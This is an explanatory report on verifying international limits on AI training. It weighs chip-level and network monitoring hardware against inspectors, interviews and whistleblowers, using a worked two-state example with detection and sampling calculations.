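# Hardware or people: how compliance with AI agreements could be verified, and whether the scalability argument for hardware holds

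## What has to be verified, and the two ways of doing it

Verification is any process by which one party checks whether another keeps to agreed rules. In arms control, states have done this with satellites, inspectors, sensors and spies. Detailed research on how governments could check limits on the training and use of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems began only in about 2023. Researchers propose two kinds of method. One uses hardware that records or restricts what AI chips do. These chips are processors specialised for training and running AI models. The other uses people, as inspectors, interviewees, whistleblowers or intelligence sources. Many of these researchers give hardware the main role, chiefly because they doubt that checking by people can scale or be reliable enough.

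As of late November 2026, no international AI agreement with a verification regime appears to be in force. Portfolio.hu's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the Council of Europe's convention on AI had still not taken effect in September. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding on military AI reached by the American and Chinese presidents in November is not in any written statement.

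### Why states want to check each other

The basic worry is that one state will restrain its AI development while others do not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes a kind of AI system that would make it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developer were careless. A state that takes care over its own systems weakens its own industry and is still exposed to other states' careless ones. This worry already shapes domestic politics. The paper notes that lobbyists in the US Congress appear to have defeated a push for regulation by arguing that strict rules would cost America its lead over China, and that the Chinese government retreated from stricter proposals of its own.

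*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each gains by defecting whatever the other does. Repeating the game can sustain cooperation, provided each player can detect a defection and punish it in later rounds.

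A simple version of the repeated game shows how much detection matters. Let cheating bring a state an extra gain g in every year that it goes on. Let q be the chance that a year's cheating comes to light at the end of that year. Discovery ends the agreement and costs the cheat c in every later year, and the state values next year at a fraction d of this one. Cheating then fails to pay only if

q × c × d/(1 − d) ≥ g.

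If d is 0.9 and the gain equals the yearly cost, an 11 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter a violation. If the gain is five times the cost, the chance has to reach 56 per cent. If the gain is ten times the cost, even certain discovery is not enough. Deterrence would then require a faster check or a heavier penalty.

So the need for verification depends on the stakes, which fits the treaty record. According to Harack and colleagues, states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only once they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten their security. Limits on advanced AI would probably need robust checks, because a state may well see a rival's secret lead in AI as an unacceptable danger.

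### The parties, the chips and a running example

In terms borrowed from computer security, a Prover must show that it complies with an agreement, and a Verifier checks. A Prover can be a company or a government. A Verifier can be a rival government or an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In a treaty between two states, each is both Prover and Verifier. Harack and colleagues design verification for a Prover that wants to demonstrate compliance but will cheat wherever it expects to get away with it.

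Most proposals start from AI chips and compute, the amount of calculation done on them. Training creates a model by using large amounts of data to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model further, and inference is the use of a model, for instance to answer users' requests. Each of these jobs is called a workload, and its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single steps of arithmetic it requires. Baker and colleagues prefer to track compute because electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up too little space to trace.

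In these accounts, verification begins with declarations, in which the Prover reports what AI chips it has and what it used them for. A full declaration of use would cover model weights, training code, training data and the data users send in. The Verifier then checks that the declarations are correct and complete.

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each have one million data-centre chips comparable to the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Each state keeps its chips in 40 data centres, with an average of 25,000 per site. They agree not to carry out any training run above 10^26 FLOP without an agreed safety test. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second in training, a run at the limit takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 116 days for an average data centre or less than three days for the whole national stock. The stock could complete about 126 such runs in a year, so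 a single forbidden run by A would use about 0.8 per cent of the annual capacity that B has to monitor.

### Four questions, and the least guarded one

Baker and colleagues took a framework that the IAEA uses and reworked it into four things for a Verifier to establish. With A as the Prover and B as the Verifier, they come to this:

1. Did the Prover run its declared workloads as declared? A might report four months of inference at a data centre where it in fact trained a new model.
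2. Do the declared workloads meet the rules? A might honestly declare a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP and hope that B fails to notice the missing safety test. To settle this, B needs evidence about the model and its test results, beyond a true account of how A produced it.
3. Did the Prover run anything undeclared on known chips? A might enter 25,000 chips as idle or under repair for a season. The check is a kind of bookkeeping, in which B estimates how much work the chips did and sees whether the declared workloads add up to it.
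4. Does the Prover have hidden chips? A might build a 41st data centre, wall off a room in one of the 40, or scatter small clusters around the country.

If A passes on all four, then no large-scale use of its chips broke the rules. "Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, which includes the run in the example. Smaller jobs mostly fall outside the scheme.

The two questions about undeclared activity are harder in principle, because A can show B a data centre more easily than it can show that no other exists. Harack and colleagues argue that the finite number of chips makes this somewhat easier. The more of the known chips' capacity B can match to declared work, the less remains for anything else. Secret chip production would make that calculation unreliable, although a country that puts its money and engineers into known factories has less of both left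 for secret ones.

A violator needs to get past only one of the four checks, and a rational one picks the check with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose B's chance of detection is 90 per cent for a false declaration, 95 per cent for a missing safety test, 80 per cent for an unreported run on known chips and 20 per cent for a hidden data centre. Its chance of catching a rational violator is then 20 per cent, and spending money to detect 99 per cent of false declarations would not improve it.

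Baker and colleagues qualify this weakest-link rule in two ways. The least guarded route may also be the most expensive, in which case a violator might accept more risk on another route. A violator might also split a run, doing half on spare capacity at known sites and half in a hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues address splitting with a margin of safety. If B looks for unexplained computing of 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the known sites, and for the same amount at hidden ones, A cannot hide a full run by dividing it between them.

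Under this rule, a fair comparison of hardware and people has to go question by question. A perfect meter on every known chip gives B no information about a data centre it has never heard of. Where one method is weak on a question, a second can make up for it, provided the two fail for different reasons. For example, if two independent checks each catch half of all violations, together they catch three quarters.

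### Devices, and the several meanings of "personnel-based"

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a device or chip feature that records, proves or restricts what AI chips do. On-chip mechanisms are part of the AI chip. One that already exists is confidential computing, which keeps data hidden during processing and produces an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of which program ran. Off-chip mechanisms are separate devices that monitor the chips, such as taps on the network between them or meters on their power supply.

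Harack and colleagues distinguish three roles for people. Staff can work under agreed controls, such as limits on physical and digital access, so that the Prover can show who does what and that nobody else is working out of sight. Staff can also be sources, if the Verifier has the right to interview anyone in a designated group or if employees have a safe way to report violations. And people can be inspectors, who visit sites to check buildings and equipment. The Oxford report also describes a similar role, the assessor, who judges code, data or models inside a tightly controlled facility.

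The RAND paper uses the word "personnel-based" differently. Baker and colleagues organise their proposal in layers, each a set of similar mechanisms that together could check every part of an agreement. One layer is on-chip, two are off-chip and three are personnel-based: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. National intelligence counts as personnel-based even though it can come from intercepted signals or hacked computers, without a human informant. The paper lists site inspections separately, among supplementary mechanisms that it describes as too narrow in scope or too easy to circumvent to verify a whole agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short brief by independent scientists, divides the methods a third way, listing human-led audits and whistleblower protections alongside software and hardware mechanisms.

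| Activity | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | UN Scientific Advisory Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Personnel-based layer | Personnel, as sources | A category of its own |
| Interviews | Personnel-based layer | Personnel, as sources | No separate entry |
| National intelligence | Personnel-based layer | Unilateral verification | No separate entry |
| Site inspections | Supplementary mechanism | Personnel, as inspectors | Closest to human-led audits |
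| Controls on staff | Outside the six layers | Personnel, under controls | No separate entry |

Some hardware-based verification also needs inspectors. The off-chip layers in the RAND paper need people to examine random samples of the sealed enclosures around monitoring devices. They also include chain-of-custody checks, in which a Verifier follows samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, largely by inspection. The paper acknowledges that "off-chip" is a loose label for these checks. A poor rating for personnel-based verification in RAND's sense is therefore not a rating of inspectors, and a good rating for off-chip hardware assumes that some inspectors are available. The broad sense is more useful for comparing people with devices. It defines personnel-based verification as verification that relies on people, whether as inspectors, interviewees, whistleblowers, intelligence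 sources or staff under agreed controls.

### Transparency against security

Whoever does the checking, a Prover that reveals enough to prove its compliance may also reveal information that a rival can use against it. This problem is called the transparency-security tradeoff. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he was concerned they might expose his security apparatus to foreign powers planning to attack him. The tradeoff is more severe when the information is more sensitive and when more of it is unrelated to the agreement. However, a state loses little by showing an inspector what its rivals already know.

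In the example, A has to consider both where its chips are and what is on them. The two studies differ somewhat on location. According to the Oxford study, armed forces that regard chips as part of their power are likely to resist telling a rival where all of them are. Baker and colleagues are less concerned, noting that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker and colleagues' view seems better for large commercial data centres, whose rough scale is visible by satellite anyway, but a military cluster in an unmarked building is a harder case.

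The contents matter more, because model weights and algorithms have direct commercial value, perhaps in time strategic value, and a thief can copy them. An inspector who walks through a data centre sees the layout, equipment and cabling, but Harack and colleagues think it very unlikely that the inspector would see anything highly sensitive. An engineer could reveal much more in an interview, so Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow, agreed list. A manufacturer could build hidden functions for espionage or sabotage into monitoring devices, so both sides would have to vet the designs and limit what the devices can transmit.

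Cryptography lets A reveal less. With a cryptographic commitment, A gives B a short string that fixes the data without disclosing it, and B can later check that the data A presents for testing is the same. The test could run in a neutral data centre that both states built and guard, or on chips with confidential computing, and B would learn only whether the model passed. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions that the confidential computing in recent chips is probably not secure against everything a state can do. If A takes that seriously, it will want physical protection around those chips before it loads its best model's weights onto them.

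## The argument for giving hardware the main role

An inspector who walks through a data centre is unlikely to see anything highly sensitive. That makes the visit easier for the host state to accept, but it also makes the inspector unlikely to notice a violation. Researchers who want hardware to do most of the checking start from this problem. They add that there are too many chips to visit, that nobody knows how often inspectors would have to come, that devices can check workloads without revealing them, and that chips are easier to track than anything else that goes into AI. Some of these premises are reasons to prefer devices to people, but others only support monitoring chips, whether devices or people do it.

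### What a visitor cannot see

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a detailed scheme for monitoring training through the chips that perform it. The scheme responds to the difficulty that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since the same type of centrifuge can produce uranium for reactors or for bombs. But uranium keeps its level of enrichment, which inspectors can measure. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that computations leave no such physical trace. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a report on a single central effort to build AI with broadly human-level abilities, draws the same contrast and concludes that verification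 may need new technology.

Harack and colleagues make the more general point that any suitable chip can carry out a given computation, and without further information nobody can tell which chip did. Satellites show the rough size of a data centre, and other sources may show what equipment it contains, but general-purpose equipment has many uses. They do not rely on finding an enormous site as a clue that a large model is being trained, because they assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites.

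Running chips do leave some traces, because they draw power and exchange data in patterns that instruments can record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites work in which software used such data to tell AI training from other jobs with 95 per cent accuracy. But nobody has systematically tested this software against operators who disguise their workloads, and detecting a training run does not show whether it was allowed.

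Computation is invisible to visiting inspectors, but the engineers who wrote the code and started the run know what it was. One of them could tell a Verifier even if the chip kept no trace. The invisibility of computation is therefore a strong argument against relying on inspectors alone, but a much weaker one against using interviews and whistleblowers.

### Too many chips, and no timetable for visiting them

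Harack and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre processors in 2023. They think a detailed inspection of even one AI data centre could be a substantial task, and that inspecting every chip at short intervals would be infeasible. Ansari thinks states could deploy physical inspection today, but also notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring, which matters because a chip can start a new job as soon as the inspector has left.

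The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects AI deployments to become larger and more numerous. In its view, one advantage of hardware is that monitoring would not depend on an auditor having enough staff to keep up.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also argue that it is harder to decide how often to inspect AI development than nuclear programs. Nuclear inspectors can base the frequency of their visits on a state's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. They can estimate this from the state's uranium stocks and enrichment plants. AI has no equivalent, because new capabilities can appear unexpectedly and the relationship between training compute and performance is poorly understood.

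In the running example, State B can calculate part of a breakout time, because the limit on compute determines how long State A would need for a forbidden run. But B cannot calculate how capable the resulting model would be. If better algorithms let A reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the average data centre would need 12 days instead of 116. B would have to revise its estimate after every such improvement, and A might keep some of them secret.

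A reliable record would make the timing of visits less important, because an inspector could read in March what a chip had done in February. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that a verification system should also prevent violations, because AI could cause harm so severe that later penalties would be pointless. They favour a secure processor that monitors the information going to and from an AI chip and blocks forbidden work. Ammann helped to develop this design, so she is not a neutral judge of its prospects. Their argument is still serious, because if the gain from cheating is large enough, even certain discovery at the end of the year will not deter a state. A device on the chip might stop a run within seconds of its breaking a rule, which visiting inspectors could not do.

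### Checks that release only a verdict

According to Harack and colleagues, the most important drawback of using human assessors is that they can remember the secrets they see, and two states can't verifiably wipe an assessor's memory as they can a computer's.

The proposed alternative is for software to do the assessment in a neutral data centre. B supplies its tests, some of them secret. Each side reviews the code before it runs, and the computer then applies the tests and releases only whether A's work complied. A computer could repeat this for many workloads without retaining anything that could later reach B.

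The UN Scientific Advisory Board finds hardware particularly attractive where the parties cannot agree on an auditor they all trust. They would still have to trust the equipment. Harack and colleagues are encouraged that cryptography already secures communication across the whole internet, and they think checking computations on a comparable scale is feasible. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because internet encryption mostly protects two cooperating parties from an outsider, whereas in verification the possible cheat owns the machine. Shavit notes that hardware security specialists generally expect an owner with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat a chip's protections.

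### Why chips and not data, algorithms or people

The last premise is that compute is the input to monitor. AI systems have three main inputs: compute, data and algorithms. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, compute has the advantages that frontier systems cannot do without it, large installations are easy to detect, governments can deny access to it, and its amount is measurable. Its production is also concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Harack and colleagues add that a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the lithography machines required to make cutting-edge chips.

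Data and algorithms are harder to control than hardware. A state that holds a dataset would find it very hard to prove that it has not copied it. Algorithms are highly sensitive, and controlling them would require restrictions on the people who know them. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring all the relevant people is probably infeasible.

These points support organising verification around chips, but they do not show that devices should do the checking, since people can do some of it. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can count chips, and a customs official can trace a shipment. The advantage of focusing on chips would shrink if compute became less important. Shavit accepts that the scheme is useful only as long as the most advanced models require large-scale training. Ansari warns that the concentration of chip production, which makes hardware controls practical, may not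 last much longer than the years needed to develop those controls.

### The Oxford verdict on personnel

Harack and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion from these premises. They consider personnel-based verification less suitable as an "independent load-bearing aspect of an agreement", meaning a part that could support the agreement by itself. In their summary, they cite security and potential unreliability as the reasons.

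The security problem is that people can leave knowing more than they came to check. The reliability problem arises because the Prover controls its own staff. In the example, A could prevent B from interviewing anyone who had seen a forbidden run, or staff the project only with people it trusted. A could show B how it manages a known team, but it could not easily show that no second team existed. The report adds that oversight of personnel does not scale as oversight through hardware does, so an agreement focused on personnel might provide much less certainty.

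Harack and colleagues reach this verdict under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work. They say that interviews and whistleblowing can be useful where the stakes are lower. They also note that states could set up personnel-based schemes comparatively quickly and use them alone or alongside other methods.

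Baker and colleagues are more favourable to relying on people. They argue that each of their three personnel-based layers (whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence) could verify compliance alone if fully implemented. They think these layers could provide some assurance with little preparation, while states could probably circumvent the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. But they also describe the effectiveness of all three personnel-based layers as unclear. Both groups therefore doubt how well people would perform against a determined state, but they differ over whether this should limit people to a supporting role.

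### Three meanings of scalability

The claim that human checking "does not scale" can refer to three separate problems, each with its own remedy: every extra chip adds to the cost of checking, people cannot watch continuously, and they cannot see what the chips computed.

When A expands its stock, B must do additional work for each extra chip. Shavit assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if A brought them to a central place. At 1,000 a year, checking each of A's million chips once would take 1,000 inspectors a full year. If A doubled its stock, B would need another 1,000 inspectors. Devices also require work for each chip, since somebody must build, vet and install them, but much of that work is needed only once.

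The continuity argument is that a device can keep recording between inspectors' visits. B could station inspectors permanently at each of A's 40 data centres, which would help against the removal of chips or the rewiring of a building. But the inspectors still couldn't see what the chips inside the closed cabinets were computing.

The most serious of the three problems for inspectors is that they cannot tell from a visit what a chip has computed. This problem has little to do with scale. It is the same for one chip as for a million, and sending more inspectors does not help.

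Interviews and whistleblowing fit none of these descriptions well. Whether they succeed depends on how many people know about a violation and whether any of them will talk. The number of chips matters only indirectly, because a larger project usually needs more staff and is harder to keep secret. The real objection to these methods is about reliability, since loyal or frightened staff may stay silent.

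### Sampling in the running example

B can reduce the cost by checking a random sample. The following calculation uses the running example to illustrate by how much, and does not come from a published study.

The example assumes that A's chips work at about 40 per cent of their top speed, and a run of 10^26 FLOP then takes up a fraction f of about 0.8 per cent of their year. Suppose that B can pick a random chip at a random moment in the year and learn which workload it was running. Call this a snapshot. Each snapshot has a chance of 1 − f of missing the forbidden run, and n independent snapshots all miss it with probability (1 − f)^n. To catch the run with probability c, B therefore needs

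n = ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − f).

For a 95 per cent chance, B needs about 380 snapshots a year, or roughly one a day for the whole country and nine or ten a year for each data centre. If A had ten times as many chips, the same run would use a tenth as large a share of them, and B would need about 3,800 snapshots.

| Size of the forbidden run | Snapshots a year with 1 million chips | Snapshots a year with 10 million chips |
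|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 380 | 3,800 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 38,000 | 380,000 |

The number of snapshots needed depends on the share of capacity that the violation uses. If the treaty limit rose in step with the number of chips, 380 snapshots would always be enough. A single inspector could collect them in less than half a year if each took as long as one of Shavit's chip inspections. The method requires more inspectors when the limit is low compared with the national stock of chips. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP and a stock of 10 million chips, B would need 380 inspectors.

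Shavit's own estimate assumes a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to make about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in that world within 30 days of its end. That would take about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate is six times the one in the table because Shavit assumes faster chips and full utilisation. Such chips finish the run in fewer chip-days, which leaves less for an inspector to find. As chips get faster, a fixed limit therefore becomes harder to verify by sampling.

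A could try to evade the sample by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit calculates that this would raise the chance of escape by less than 5 per cent, because each chip would face more rounds of sampling. A could also divide the run into a thousand jobs that each look harmless. Harack and colleagues consider this possible, but they think random tests of small jobs would catch a large attempt, so B would not have to test them all. B would not need many snapshots to meet a tight deadline either. If the whole run fell within one month, about 30 snapshots would catch it with 95 per cent probability, or 360 over a year of monthly checks.

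A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove a violation, since A could have stopped before reaching the limit. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. To catch runs at the limit itself, a Verifier can set its detection threshold at half the limit. In the example, it would then need about 750 snapshots instead of 380, which is still a small job.

### The record that an inspector needs

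The calculation works only if each snapshot reveals what the chip was running. An inspector who visits a randomly chosen chip can't tell its workload by looking at it, and the workload may have changed since the chosen moment. To sample past work, the inspector needs a record that A cannot forge.

In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model's weights that the chip holds at random moments and stores a cryptographic commitment to them. The timing has to be random because A could otherwise swap in false weights just before each copy. A must then explain each commitment with a transcript of the training run that produced those weights. The inspector confirms the chip's serial number, reads the commitments and looks for signs of tampering. If A has hidden the records of a forbidden run, the sample of inspected chips will probably include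 one that was used in it.

Hardware and inspectors depend on each other in this scheme. The device lets inspectors see past computation, and sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. But the figure of 380 is for a system that states do not yet have. Harack and colleagues mostly set Shavit's scheme aside because chips with this logging feature were not available. Ansari places proof-of-training methods among those that still require research and development, and finds that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are generally the least mature. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, expert estimates of what useful hardware-based verification between states would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

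Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, including physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. In the example, A might let a resident team from B examine the code and data for every large run and watch the engineers start it. B could then do without some of the logging, but its team would learn much of what A most wants to protect. The team would also need some assurance that the machines ran the code it had examined.

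### What people would still have to do

The premises about invisible computation and human memory support well the claim that verification needs hardware to observe computations without exposing everything about them. This claim is easy to confuse with the stronger one that hardware can replace people, but much of the evidence against the stronger claim comes from the proposals themselves.

People have to vet the devices first. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects that several parties would have to audit both hardware and software before anyone could be confident that they contained no secret "backdoors". Both technical schemes in the Oxford report assume that the two sides inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously.

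Harack and colleagues identify three jobs that a reasonable number of inspectors could do: check all the hardware in a data centre at the outset, recheck small parts of it after maintenance or when the Verifier demands a visit, and make random inspections where certain checks are possible only on site. The initial check looks like the largest job. At the minimum pace Shavit assumes, it would take 25 inspector-years for the average data centre in the example. A state that wanted to finish sooner would have to accept a quicker examination of each chip or use many more inspectors for the first year.

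Inspectors would still be needed because devices can be attacked. Shavit expects an inspector to notice the damage from most physical attacks on a chip, particularly if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. An inspector could visit the site, or A could keep foreigners out of its data centres by sending the selected chips to a neutral place. Either way, a person or a laboratory has to examine the chip.

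Chips outside the system are a larger problem. AI chips also run other work, such as climate models, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network. Until there is one, some chips would have to be exempt from the logging. Harack and colleagues ask how much a Verifier should worry if a perfect system covers 80 per cent of the Prover's hardware. In the example, it should worry a great deal, because the other 20 per cent would be 200,000 chips, enough to complete a forbidden run in about two weeks. Finding hidden data centres is also a task for inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies, with help from satellites and trade records.

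Somebody must also interpret odd results. If 1 per cent of B's 380 snapshots failed to match a declared workload because of faults or lost records, B would have about four unexplained cases a year and would need a way to tell a broken chip from a violation. Automatic rules could settle some of them, but if a single unexplained case could end the treaty, both governments would probably want a person to look at it.

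Harack and colleagues discuss whether verification needs humans in the loop and leave the choice to the negotiators. They suggest that human assessors could fill in while researchers develop automated tests, make broader judgements than those tests allow, look for flaws in the test results, and take over when software raises an alarm or the Verifier challenges a particular item. Microsoft and Huawei already allow something similar by letting governments examine source code in tightly controlled facilities.

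B may trust a human assessor with good tools more than it trusts software alone, but A will fear what the assessor might remember. The Oxford proposal is meant to limit that risk by placing the assessor in a neutral data centre, with access only to items that A has agreed to reveal. For each judgement, the assessor sends out one bit of information, compliant or not. The channel could be as simple as a flag that both sides can see from outside the building.

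Afterwards, the assessor might have to agree not to work for any government or leading AI company for some years. In the most extreme version, the assessor would live and work for years at a site cut off from outside networks. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most cases, but they would keep it in reserve for a dispute that might otherwise bring down an important agreement.

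How useful a human assessor is also depends on what they are reviewing. Training data and finished models can run from gigabytes to petabytes, and Harack and colleagues question whether a person could find anything in them that the software had missed. A plan for how a model will carry out a task is much shorter, and a human reader might notice a flaw in its logic that an automated test would miss.

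## How monitoring hardware checks what chips compute

A person can read the plan for a training run but not the months of computation that follow, so monitoring hardware has to turn that computation into a record that the Prover cannot falsify and that the Verifier can test without learning the Prover's secrets. No single device produces such a record for all four of the Verifier's questions, so Baker and colleagues assign different mechanisms to each question.

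| What the Verifier has to establish | On-chip mechanism | Off-chip mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Declared work is what the chips did | Signed certificates | Network taps, or re-running parts of the work |
| Declared work meets the rules | Tests on the Prover's own chips | Tests on separate trusted chips |
| Known chips did nothing else | Signed certificates | Network taps, or power and other analog sensors |
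| There are no hidden chips | Chips that block forbidden work | Tracking chips from the factory, or servers that block forbidden work |

A feature inside the chip has direct access to the code and data. A device outside the chip measures the traffic on a cable or the current in a power line, and verifiers can only infer the computation from those measurements, with a margin of error. But states can add outside devices to chips they already own.

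### Certificates signed by the AI chip

On-chip verification begins with secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software (its firmware and operating system). This software controls everything the chip does afterwards, so it can make the chip keep records. The chip's vendor normally decides which software to approve, but Baker and colleagues think the parties could transfer that authority to the Verifier by revoking the vendor's cryptographic keys. The chip also needs its own private key, which A cannot read or overwrite, so that B can tell genuine records from forged ones.

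When A loads a job, the system software would require A to state whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be. The software would compare this declaration with the code and data on the chip. When the job ends, the chip would sign a certificate recording which code and data produced which model.

B also has to know that A has handed over every certificate. One solution is a counter on each chip that can only go up. If the counter stands at 412 and A presents 411 certificates, one is missing. Alternatively, each certificate could state how many chip-hours the job took, and B could check whether the total matches how long the chips ran.

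Confidential computing lets the two sides combine secrets on such a chip. A encrypts its model, B encrypts its test questions, and both read the program that will run the test. Each then gives access only to that program on one particular machine. The chip runs the program and signs the result. A never sees the questions, so it cannot prepare the model for them, and B never sees the model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has used this technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

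Ansari describes two limits of the technology. The versions reviewed did not support jobs spread over several AI chips, and the largest training runs use thousands of chips. Nvidia had suggested adding this support in its next generation. The encryption methods are also built into the hardware, so if someone breaks one of them, the owner has to replace the chip.

On-chip records could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the software still has to identify what it is recording. A might disguise the weights of a forbidden model as ordinary data, and Baker and colleagues list such disguises among the open research problems. A might also slip chips without the required software into a cluster, where they would exchange data and record nothing. To prevent this, each recording chip would have to require a certificate from every chip it connects to.

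Trusting the chip is a harder problem for B, because A's own industry may have designed and made it. B could take a sample of chips apart, removing up to 100 layers one by one and scanning each with an electron microscope. This destroys the sample and shows only that the chip matches its published design, so B must also check the design for backdoors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and others, which concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. One form of sabotage alters the chemical treatment of the silicon without changing the layout.

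If researchers later find a flaw in the silicon, the manufacturer usually cannot repair it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing A's million chips would cost $30 billion. Such features have had security failures before, so B would have reason to expect this cost.

### Taps on the network

A separate monitoring device can make verification more secure without either side having to rebuild the AI chip. A network tap copies the data that pass through a cable, and how useful it is depends on the cable. The links between neighbouring chips, and between a chip and its memory, carry terabytes per second. Tapping these links would reveal the most, but it would require a redesign because much of the hardware is proprietary and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip. Links between servers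 carry around 100 gigabytes per second over more modular equipment, so a tap is easier to fit there, but it misses data that stay within a server.

Even a tap between servers would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so it has to store either random samples of the data or only hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from the data, and it serves as the cryptographic commitment.

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting the taps on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. Their gateway would hash everything that enters or leaves and send B only the hashes. This is meant to make it infeasible for A to get the results of secret work out through the tapped cables, though A could still secretly train a model.

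A will worry that B's tap transmits more than hashes, so an optical splitter in the outgoing fibre gives A a copy of everything B receives. A recalculates the hashes from its own stored traffic and confirms that nothing else went out. The splitter can be as simple as two fused strands of glass, which both sides can inspect.

B will worry that A's ordinary traffic carries hidden messages. Some fields in data packets hold arbitrary numbers that could encode a message, so the gateway replaces those numbers with random ones. To generate each random number, both sides commit to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result. A could also send messages through the timing of packets, so the gateway releases them on a fixed schedule.

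The largest remaining gap is in the answers that AI models give to users. Small rounding differences mean that B cannot demand that a repeated calculation match perfectly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that A could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or part of a word). A cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. At the same rate per chip, one of A's average data centres would need less than three weeks. The main remedy is to make inference exactly repeatable, which many systems already allow if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same.

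Encryption causes a different problem, since a hash of encrypted data is of little use unless the later test can decrypt the data. The gateway can sit behind the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, or A can store the keys and supply them once they are no longer in use. Inside a cluster, confidential computing may encrypt the traffic between chips. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing the keys only to chips that A oversees, or leaving confidential computing off in normal operation. B therefore cannot assume that the on-chip and network layers will each work as well together as they do alone.

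Cankaya and colleagues have simulated parts of the gateway in software but have not yet validated the whole design on real equipment. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design depends on the tapped cables being the only way for data to leave, so somebody has to guard the building and look for hidden transmitters.

### One declared run, from commitment to verdict

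*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that uses the same kind of tap, follows one user request from capture to verdict. A training run could go through the same stages if the tapped perimeter enclosed all the chips working on it and if its checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) crossed a tapped cable on their way to storage.

Suppose A declares a training run slightly above the treaty limit, on 25,000 chips at one data centre for 120 days, and declares that the finished model passed the agreed safety test. Both sides have inspected the cabling, and guards and sensors monitor the perimeter.

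1. **Commitment.** While the run proceeds, the tap hashes the training data going in and the checkpoints coming out. It sends B the hashes, and A keeps the data. Both sides record when each hash arrives, so A cannot invent a different history later.
2. **Labelling.** A writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which checkpoint or batch of data. B treats this as a claim to test.
3. **Challenge.** B picks random minutes of the run and sends the matching hashes over a one-way link into a sealed evaluation room at A's data centre.
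4. **Disclosure inside the room.** A supplies the data behind those hashes, together with the code and settings. Each side has a small computer of its own in the room, and both computers check that the data produce the hashes to which A committed.
5. **Re-run.** The small computers are too slow to repeat the training, so they pass the inputs to ordinary AI chips and withhold the result that A claimed. A sabotaged chip cannot fake a match with a result it never received. The small computers then make the comparison.
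6. **Screening.** Software checks that the work was the declared training and that the model from the final checkpoint passes the safety test.
7. **Verdict.** The two sides' computers compare conclusions and release a result only if they agree. If all is well, B might receive nothing more than the list of hashes it challenged.

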